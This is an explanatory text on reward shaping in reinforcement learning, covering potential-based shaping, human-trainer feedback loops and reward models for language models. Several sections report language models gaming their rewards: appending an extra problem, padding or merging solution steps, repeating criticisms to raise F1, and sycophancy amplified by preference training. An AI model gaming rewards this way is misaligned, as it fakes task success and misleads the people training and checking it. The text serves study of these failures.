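The formula needs the factor γ. Without it, the bonuses would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which gives 10, 10 and −20. These add up to zero, but an agent that discounts future rewards gives less weight to the penalty because it comes last, so the agent would gain 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8 on each lap.

The bonuses cancel on any route, not just on loops. Suppose an agent starts in s₀ and goes on to s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses are

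[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Φ(s₁) appears once with weight +γ and once with weight −γ, Φ(s₂) appears with +γ² and −γ², and so on for every later state. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀).

So whatever the agent does after leaving s₀, the bonuses change its return by the same amount. For every policy, including the best one,

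Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value with the bonuses and Q is the value without them. The level of the values changes by a different amount in each state. The spread and the ranking of the actions within a state stay the same, and so do their advantages. As Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly the best with the bonuses is therefore also nearly the best without them.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the rewards for moves between states is safe in every task, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure.

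The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the three-square corridor, these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the goal has a value of 0. Using them as potentials with γ = 0.9 gives the following rewards, including the original +1 for reaching the goal.

| Square | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.19 |

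Every correct move now earns 0, and every wrong move immediately brings a penalty equal to the reward it would eventually have lost. The agent no longer has to wait for information to travel back from the goal. RUDDER's key example has the same form, with γ = 1 and the predicted total reward as the potential.

A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They report that such potentials can greatly reduce learning time.

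### The same effect without any bonuses

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that raising a Q-learning agent's starting estimates can give it the same benefit as the bonuses. One agent receives the bonuses, while another receives only the original rewards but starts with its estimate for every action in each state s higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their estimates always change by the same amounts.

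To see why, write the second agent's estimates as Q(s,a) + Φ(s), where Q(s,a) is the first agent's estimate. The second agent's error after a move is

r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can come out of the maximum. The error is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

which is the first agent's error, bonus included. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents choose in the same way from either table. The result also covers related methods, including those with eligibility traces.

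For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping affects what the agent tries early on and how quickly its estimates become accurate, but this influence fades as the agent learns. Wiewiora suggests that designers set the starting estimates instead and leave the rewards alone. With a neural network, designers can't easily choose the starting estimate for each state, so shaping bonuses are still useful there.

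Something similar holds for policy gradient agents, which have no table. The bonuses lower the return G that follows state s by exactly Φ(s), so the update uses G − Φ(s) instead of G. This is equivalent to using Φ(s) as a baseline, which doesn't change the average update.

### Episodes that end with credit unpaid

An episodic task may end before later steps cancel the agent's last reward for partial progress. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then depends on where the episode ended, and therefore on the agent's actions.

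*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing, but the designer gives it a potential of 1,000, while entering the second earns 100 and its potential is only 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the one that earns nothing whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

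The solution is to treat the potential as 0 in the state where an episode ends, even if a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in other episodes. Grześ points out that cancelling the bonus for the last move is not enough, because the agent would still keep the credit for the state before that move.

The same reasoning explains why a constant bonus on every step is harmless in a continuing task but can make an agent wander in an episodic one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). If the final state has this potential too, the bonuses don't cancel out by the end of the episode, and their total depends on how long the episode lasted.

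Setting the final potential to 0 has a drawback. If only the goal earns reward, every episode that misses the goal then has the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. An agent that runs out of time one step from the goal gets the same return as one that never moved. It still receives useful bonuses along the way, but the last step cancels them all.

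### A safe bonus can still slow learning

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives square 1 of the corridor, the dead end, a potential of 1 and every other square a potential of 0. Wiewiora's result implies that the agent behaves like one whose estimates start at 1 in square 1 and 0 elsewhere.

If a greedy agent happens to move left the first time it is in square 2, its estimate for moving left from there becomes positive, while its estimate for moving right stays at 0. The estimates it keeps updating shrink towards 0 but never reach it, so the agent never moves right from square 2 and never finds the goal. Moving right is still the best policy, so the proof still holds. An agent that explores at random would eventually discover this, but Wiewiora warns that when starting estimates are too low, the time to find a goal can grow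 exponentially with the size of the task.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's starting value estimates are unsuitable. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid, so every correct move earned 0 and every wrong move earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 0 soon learned the task, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps.

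An agent whose value estimates start at 1 has to try every action, often several times, before the estimates fall far enough to be useful. If they start at −1, the agent tries too few actions. With γ = 0.95, a wrong move that earns −0.02 moves that action's estimate towards −0.02 − 0.95 = −0.97, which is still higher than the −1 for untried actions, so the agent repeats the mistake.

Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the final one. They choose the constant so that a move with no progress leaves the starting estimates roughly unchanged. In grid tasks with reward only at the goal, agents reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their starting estimates.

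The results were less reliable when each step gave a reward of −1 instead. With starting estimates of 0 and γ = 0.95, the matching constant potential is −20. Because the final potential has to be 0, any move that ended an episode earned an extra 20, even if the episode ended because time ran out. Some agents learned quickly, but others kept returning to wherever an earlier episode had timed out and did not recover during training.

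They also tested DQN on two standard tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1, the potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested, one of them zero, and did best with the constant that cancelled the penalty for each step. In Cart Pole, the potential was higher when the pole was more upright. Shaping helped with some constants, but agents trained with others scored close to zero. In theory, none of these constants changes which policy is best, so the differences must come from how the agents learn.

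Discounting can also make the bonus for a small improvement negative. At γ = 0.99, the bonus for leaving a state with a potential of 100 is 99% of the next state's potential minus 100, which is negative if the move raises the potential by less than about 1.01. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potentials grow exponentially towards the goal.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potentials as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the conditions under which this is safe. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy stays the same if the bonus is

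F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the version of the potential in use at step t. The credit the agent gets for entering a state must match what it pays on leaving. If it receives 8 for entering and the designer lowers the potential to 5 before it leaves, it keeps 3, and it may learn to come back for more.

This mistake is easy to make with agents such as DQN, which store old experiences and learn from them again. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent enters but not of the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current version of the potential function is safe at that moment, but each new version changes the values the network has to learn. Bahrpeyma notes that the proofs don't show how well a network learns under these changes. Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold for changing potentials.

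Exploration bonuses, such as extra reward for visiting new places, are not usually differences in potential, so they can change the best policy. Researchers have tried to convert them into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a demonstration that one such conversion can still change it. Another method gives the agent the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all by the end of the episode.

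Taking back the whole bonus can also remove its benefit. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration, earlier corrections of this kind did no better than training without exploration bonuses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, and corrects it only enough to stop worse actions from becoming more rewarding than better ones. This kept the benefit of exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. But the correction relies on the agent's value estimates, and the guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

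### When does shaping save data?

Proofs that shaping is safe do not show that it helps. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 analysis by Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong based on the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives information about it. If shaping makes this horizon short, the time an agent needs to learn depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

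In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how a rough estimate of each state's value can reduce how much an agent needs to explore. They assume that a state's true best value is never more than β times its estimate. If β = 2 and the estimate for a room is 0.1, nothing in that room can be worth more than 0.2, so an agent that already knows a route worth 0.5 can ignore the room.

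Their algorithm explores less in states where the designer's estimate is low, and it caps its own value estimates at β times the designer's. They proved that the reward lost while learning has two parts. The first grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The second is what an ordinary exploring agent would lose in a smaller task containing only the states that the estimate could not rule out. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the estimate rules out the left half, it has about half as much to explore.

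Shaping therefore saves the most data when it lets an agent skip large parts of the task, and accurately estimating the value of a route that already looks promising helps less. If the estimate is too low where the reward is, however, the agent may skip that part too. Gupta and colleagues show that their algorithm can learn a suitable β during training. Their analysis covers tabular problems, and their algorithm does not add potential differences to the reward.

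Gupta and colleagues also note that people rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping in practice. Most use hand-designed rewards that could change the best policy, and many rewards for language models are of this kind too.

### Partial credit for language models

Potential-based bonuses would have no effect on GRPO when each answer gets a single total reward. If γ = 1 and the potential is 0 at the end of every answer, the bonuses for each answer add up to minus the prompt's potential. All answers in a group have the same prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes the bonuses.

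Partial credit helps GRPO by giving failed answers different totals, but for the same reason it cannot have the guarantee. Suppose a model can either leave a task half done for a sure reward of 0.4, or attempt all of it with a 30% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earn nothing. Leaving the task half done earns more on average, even though it never succeeds. The full attempt would earn more only if the model could succeed more than 40% of the time. Partial credit is therefore most likely to mislead when success is rare, which is also when it is most useful.

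A model can also find ways to collect credit for steps that do not help. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution as well as the result. To create its training data, they had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and took a majority vote on each step. They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each.

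During this training, a model learned to append an extra problem to its answers. Its reward reached the maximum of 1.0 while its accuracy fell to almost zero. Rahman and colleagues prevent this with a format check that gives an answer a reward of 0 unless it has exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

They also saw models manipulate the number of steps. One of their rewards was

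0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the reward model accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

A rejected solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.3. Adding 16 trivial but correct steps makes 19 of 20 correct and raises the reward to 0.38. Using fewer steps can also raise the reward. An accepted solution with one bad step in four earns 0.9, but merging everything into a single step that the reward model marks as correct would earn 1.

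The best model Rahman and colleagues report was trained only on the reward model's final verdict, with no separate credit for steps. The reward model still checked the steps and explained its judgements before reaching that verdict. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
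| Verdict after judging each step | 44.1% |
| Verdict after judging and explaining each step | 47.4% |

So judging individual steps can be useful even when adding up credit for them is risky. The format check blocks the extra problem, but it would not stop a model from changing how it divides a solution into steps.

### Repeating whatever earns credit

Reward models trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit partial credit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained one to write critiques of answers and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. At first, the reward was recall, the share of the human criticisms that also appeared in the model's critique. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

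The next version used F1, a score that also counts precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one. If a person made 3 criticisms and the model lists 30 that include all of them, its recall is 100% but its F1 is about 18%, so long lists of guesses no longer score well.

Late in training, however, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and its reward for the critiques kept rising while its reward for the final judgement fell. Suppose the model makes six criticisms and three match, giving an F1 of 67%. If the scorer counts every repetition, writing each matching criticism ten times makes 30 out of 33 correct and raises F1 to 95%. In response, the researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

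Both versions failed in much the same way as the bicycle reward, because the model could get more reward by repeating something than by doing the task better. The falling reward for the final judgement revealed the problem. If the researchers had tracked only the combined reward, they might have taken longer to notice it.

Adding up step scores creates the same incentive. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identifies this summing as a main cause of exploitation with process reward models. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9. Adding five filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the total to 6.4. If the return is the lowest score among the remaining steps, it stays at 0.2 until the model fixes the weak step. According to the survey, this change substantially reduces the exploitation.

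Taking the minimum stops a model from gaining reward by padding, but it still depends on the scores being accurate. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that process reward models often rely on superficial consistency rather than on how one step of reasoning leads to another. The model being trained could therefore raise its lowest score by making a bad step look more consistent.

Another way to stop repetition is to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best. For example, if each step carries a penalty of 1, an agent will take a two-step detour to collect a one-time bonus of 3, even if the milestone is useless. But the agent loses no more task reward than the bonus is worth, a limit that doesn't hold when it gets a bonus on every step.

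### Rewards for length

Length can affect reward even when nobody intends it to. *Reward Under Attack* cites studies in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. A length penalty would counter this, but it could make a short wrong answer score better than a long attempt that might succeed. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token attempt with a 40% chance of earning 1 would receive an average reward of −0.1, while giving up immediately would receive about 0.

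*Length Value Model* (2026) suggests a way to use length as guidance without rewarding answers for being short. It trains a predictor of how much of an answer remains and proposes a potential based on that prediction. A token that brings the end closer than expected would earn a bonus, but the bonuses would cancel over the whole answer. The proposal depends on keeping the predictor fixed during training, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the predictor changes along with the model being trained.

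## What goes wrong when people supply the reward?

People usually reward an agent to tell it that it is doing well. An agent that tries to collect as much total reward as possible can learn something they never meant to teach. For example, if a trainer praises every step in the right direction, the agent may learn to walk back and forth to keep earning praise.

A TAMER agent avoids this problem by taking the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER to let people train agents without knowing how the agents learn.

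People typically press a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are responding to, so TAMER divides each reward among recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it. For example, if each step lasts 0.8 seconds and all delays between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds are equally likely, a button press 0.3 seconds into a step gives 60% of the reward to the current action and 40% to the previous one.

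An agent that acts more often has to spread each reward over more actions. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used TAMER on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They assumed that a person's reward came 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action it was meant for, which spread each reward over about 18 actions.

An agent that ignores future reward (γ = 0) learns more easily but leaves more work for the trainer. It can learn which action to take in each situation, but not that the purpose is to reach a goal, so the trainer has to teach it every step.

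Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that earlier projects also gave little weight to future human reward. Discount factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9, but most of these projects used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was weighted at only 13% of its full value.

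### Trainers give more praise than punishment

Adding up human reward is risky partly because people tend to give more positive reward than negative. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8% of all reward signals were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative.

Knox and Stone found the same tendency in two of their own datasets, from 27 people who trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who trained agents on the mountain car task. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game, but their trainers still gave them more positive reward than negative.

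### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every step towards a goal and 0 for every step away from it. An agent next to the goal can step away and come back forever, earning 0, 1, 0, 1. This loop averages 0.5 per step, so at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If reaching the goal ends the episode, stepping onto it is worth only 1.

If the agent starts with the step away, the exact value of the loop is γ/(1 − γ²). The trainer's reward for reaching the goal must be larger than this, or the agent will do better by never finishing.

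| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Button presses needed at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 50 |
| 1 | Unlimited | No number is enough |

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a repeatable loop of behaviour whose total reward is above zero, like the circles the simulated cyclist rode when it was rewarded for progress. A designer can check a programmed reward for such loops before training starts, but a trainer would have to avoid creating them while reacting to the agent in real time.

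### Experiments with human trainers

In their first test, Knox and Stone used the recorded rewards of the 19 mountain car trainers to build a fixed reward model for each person. They then used each model to train new agents with 15 different discount factors. The agents had 4,000 episodes to learn in, each lasting at most 400 steps.

At γ = 1, the car never reached the top of the hill in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. The same happened with 18 of the models at γ = 0.99. The agents still earned reward, and with every model they collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. At γ = 1, they often drove well at first and then quickly got worse. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and all of them drove in loops.

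However, these people had trained TAMER agents, which respond only to immediate reward. They might have rewarded an agent differently if it had been adding up their rewards from the start.

The second experiment therefore had people train such agents directly. Online participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They could press one key for a reward of +1 and another for −1, and each trained an agent with one of five discount factors. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. The agent updated its values for all the squares about 40 times per step, so it could quickly find the best policy for whatever rewards it expected. Poor results would come mainly from what the agent was trying to maximise, not from slow learning.

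The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents reached the water five times within 300 steps. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, but not at γ = 0.7. Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

At each discount factor (γ), the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those that did. Trainers also seem to have adapted to their agents. All of them gave more praise than punishment when γ was 0, but most gave more punishment when γ was 0.99 or 1. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

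This adaptation was usually not enough to remove the loops. By the end of training, 35 of the 42 trainers (83%) had created at least one positive circuit (a loop with net positive reward), including half of those who gave more punishment than praise. The seven who created none had all given at least about 1.6 times as much punishment as praise.

### Counting the reward after the goal

One remedy is to make the task continuing, so that rewards still count after the agent reaches the goal and returns to the start.

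When the trainer rewards every step towards the goal, an agent that keeps walking the correct route now earns 1 per step, a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. Going back and forth still earns a total of only about 50. Finishing is now the better choice because it no longer ends the agent's rewards. A trainer's general tendency to give positive reward also becomes harmless in principle, since adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task does not change the best policy.

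Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents performed about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal five times. More praise was no longer associated with worse performance.

Agents with high discount factors also seemed to have learned more about the purpose of the task. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times and started them from each of ten squares off the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the goal from all ten squares. When the researchers blocked the usual route near the goal, 9 of these 19 agents found another way. Only one agent did so at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1 and none at discount factors below 0.9. The comparison is imperfect because some agents may have visited more of the test squares during training than others.

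These results are the main argument against always using γ = 0. An agent that has learned where the goal is can cope with changes the trainer never prepared it for, and might find a better route than the trainer knows.

### Why the problem came back in larger tasks

The agent in these experiments could update every square many times per step because there were only 30. In larger tasks, agents mostly update the states near them, as Q-learning does.

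To study this, Knox and Stone replaced the full updates with local ones, made by planning routes of up to 40 steps from the agent's current square. They kept the continuing task and γ = 0.99. Agents with full updates first reached the goal after a median of 70 steps, compared with 250 for agents with local updates. Agents with local updates were also much less likely to reach the goal ten times.

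Knox and Stone think positive reward is again the cause. When rewards are mostly positive and estimates start at 0, the agent comes to prefer squares whose estimates it has already updated, much as the greedy agent in the corridor kept walking into the wall. Human reward adds a difficulty, because a trainer can't reward the steps near the goal if the agent never gets there.

With local updates, agents did not clearly do better in the continuing version of the grid than in the episodic one. They may have been less likely to lose a good route after finding it, since 4 of 11 lost it in the continuing version and 7 of 9 in the episodic version, but the samples are too small to be sure.

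In mountain car, where the agent also used local updates, turning the task into a continuing one did help at discount factors of 0.3 and above. At γ = 0.99, the agent needed about 153 fewer steps per episode, but performance still fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7.

### Other ways to prevent loops

If every reward were negative, no loop could give the agent a positive total reward. But the agent might then end the episode by falling into a nearby pit instead of going on to the goal, as it might with a penalty on every step.

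Knox and Stone added such a pit to the grid and tested 59 more trainers, all with γ = 0.99. Agents again did best on the continuing task with full updates. On the episodic version, agents with local updates outperformed those with full updates, possibly because the agents with local updates were worse at finding the positive circuits. A more capable learner can therefore do worse at the intended task if the wrong behaviour earns more reward.

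Another option is to start with high value estimates, so that the agent explores instead of staying near the first squares that earned praise. But the agent would then spend a long time doing things the trainer had discouraged, and the trainer might conclude that it wasn't learning. Knox and Stone suggest starting with mildly optimistic estimates or with an estimate of the average reward, but they did not test either. Reward centering could also help by subtracting the average level of praise, although Naik and colleagues tested it with programmed rewards, not human ones.

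Knox and Stone recommend low discount factors for practical use. They think research should instead move toward high discount factors and continuing tasks, because agents trained that way could learn goals as well as individual actions.

### Reward as a message

Another explanation for positive circuits is that people don't intend the learner to maximise their rewards. Suppose parents give their child candy for using the toilet. The child could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or infer from the reward that it is the right thing to do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue that people usually expect learners to draw the second conclusion.

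In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. They saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain combinations of reward and punishment to nothing.

By these judgements, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that a dog could repeat to gain more reward. One six-step loop followed the path most of the way, then returned to the start through the garden. Its total reward averaged +1.20, even though people punished the dogs for entering the garden. Four of its six moves were correct, including the move out of the garden, so its total would still have been positive if people had punished each wrong move as strongly as they rewarded each correct one.

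These trainers had no general bias towards praise, with an average response of −0.03, yet nearly all of them created positive circuits. The average amount of praise therefore matters less than which actions receive it, and asking trainers to balance praise and punishment would not necessarily solve the problem.

People used two main strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as Ho and colleagues had expected. Another 16 mostly responded to where the dog ended up, so they rewarded it for staying on the path even when it was going the wrong way. The second strategy would cause problems even in a continuing task, because if every step on the path earns 1, going back and forth is as good as walking to the house.

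The kind of reward made little difference to how many people created positive circuits, even though praise and scolding sound more like messages than food and shocks do. In a second version, 36 of the 40 people who used only physical rewards and punishments created positive circuits, as did 35 of the 40 who used only verbal ones.

People may also create loops because they don't notice them. Ho and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by having 37 people train a single dog for eight simulated days. The trainers believed they were teaching the dog, but its improvement was programmed in advance. On the last day, the dog walked the whole six-step loop, and the trainers gave it a total reward of +0.67 on average. This is better evidence that the trainers were not trying to remove the loop, although they saw the dog complete it only once.

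An agent can be designed to treat reward as a message. It starts with a set of policies that the trainer might want and uses each response to update their probabilities:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | policy) × P(policy)

For example, suppose the agent initially gives left and right equal probability of being the correct move in some square, and the trainer's responses are accurate 90% of the time. One reward for moving right raises the probability that right is correct to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. The agent has no reason to go back and collect more, because further rewards would only confirm its estimate.

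This removes the incentive to loop, but the agent still has to interpret the trainer's rewards correctly. If it treats every reward as a sign of a correct move, and the trainer rewards any step on the path, it will learn that moving in either direction along the path is correct.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

Trainers also respond to whether an agent is improving. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog that behaved badly, fairly well or very well for the first two episodes. In the third episode, all the dogs took the same fairly good route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The table shows how people responded to the first step of this route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

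| Earlier behaviour | Average response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Fairly good | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others punished. A method such as TAMER, which assumes each action has a fixed human reward, would treat this difference as noise or as a change of mind.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a mediocre one 5 and a bad one 0. The mediocre action's advantage is about +5 when the agent nearly always chooses the bad action, but falls to about −5 once the agent nearly always chooses the good one.

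The advantage also explains why a trainer might give less praise as an agent improves. If the agent chooses the good action half the time and the bad one otherwise, the good action has an advantage of 5. That advantage falls to 1 when the agent chooses the good action 90% of the time, and to 0.1 when it does so 99% of the time.

Their method, COACH, puts the trainer's feedback f directly into the policy gradient update:

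θ ← θ + α f ∇ ln π(a|s)

If f is the advantage, this update has the same average direction as an ordinary policy gradient update. The agent needs no value estimates because the trainer has already compared the action with the agent's usual behaviour.

The dog experiment supports the idea that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but it doesn't show that feedback equals the advantage. One dog had always taken the fairly good route and took it again, so its first step had an advantage of 0. People gave that step −18.3 on average, apparently because they were also comparing it with the best route.

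MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. The comparison was informal, and the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to take advantage of COACH.

COACH also needs a suitable allowance for the trainer's reaction time. The robot's trainer needed 0.2 seconds, or six steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep neural networks, found that a delay of one step, or just over a second, worked for its task and trainers.

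Designers can't always know what kind of feedback a trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered feedback that gives an action's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether it was correct, or its advantage. They point out that COACH can choose badly when feedback is the immediate reward, because it does not discount later rewards. For example, if one route earns 4 and then 10 while another earns 10 and then nothing, the first is better only when the discount factor γ is above 0.6, but COACH would choose it even when γ is lower.

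Their version, E-COACH, includes the discount factor, and they proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. In a simulated grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

However, E-COACH adds up future feedback, so it can bring back positive circuits. Its proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that the feedback continues forever. If the episode ends at the goal, a correct last move earns only 1, while stepping away and back forever is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. E-COACH allows more interpretations of feedback, but its guarantee does not cover tasks that end at a goal, where Knox and Stone found the problem.

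### What happens when praise fades

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. They may be tired, or they may see no need to keep praising something the agent already does well. Ho and colleagues' results support the second explanation, at least partly. When they extended their experiment so that the dog performed perfectly for seven straight days, praise for correct steps fell steadily but did not disappear. By then, the total reward for the six-step loop was no longer clearly different from zero.

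An agent that treats feedback as reward can abandon the right behaviour when praise fades. Suppose an agent has learned a value of 1 for a correct action and 0.3 for an alternative, considers only immediate reward and has a step size of 0.1. If the trainer stops responding and the agent counts silence as a reward of 0, the value of the correct action falls below 0.3 after 12 more repetitions. The agent then switches to the alternative, even though the trainer stopped responding because the agent was doing well. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an earlier online chat-room agent that ran into difficulties with diminishing feedback.

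TAMER can have the same problem, depending on how it handles steps without feedback. Some versions ignore them, but the one in Knox and Stone's grid experiments counted them as a reward of 0.

A little praise for a behavior can make TAMER unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train their robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying still, and it started to move forward.

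This happened because TAMER moves its prediction towards each new reward. If it predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a single reward of 1 for staying, with a step size of 0.5, lowers that prediction to 2.5, below the one for moving. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and silence changes nothing.

COACH has the opposite weakness if a trainer mildly praises mistakes. Any positive feedback strengthens the action the agent has just taken, even if another action would have earned more. Over many updates, the agent should still come to prefer the better action, but a trainer who is generally positive makes learning noisier, as a missing baseline does in other policy gradient methods.

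### From button presses to reward models

People who train language models usually compare answers instead of rewarding each action as it happens. A reward model learns from these comparisons and then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. In a common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a difference of 1 between the scores means that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every score would not change any of these probabilities.

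Comparisons avoid the problem of trainers who praise everything, because someone who likes both answers still has to choose one. Giving each complete answer a single score also prevents the simplest kind of loop, in which an agent collects the same reward repeatedly before finishing. But people comparing answers can still prefer the wrong things.

A weak preference among people can become a strong tendency in a model trained on their choices. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher. When a language model is trained on these scores, agreeable answers have a positive advantage whenever the two kinds appear together, so training keeps making them more likely, rather than stopping at 60%, until something else limits the change.

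Training can also find rare answers that the reward model scores far too highly. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising after the quality of the answers has started to fall. Suppose most answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives each one a score equal to its quality. One answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, so it gets a score of 10 although its quality is −5. The table shows the effect of generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

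| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

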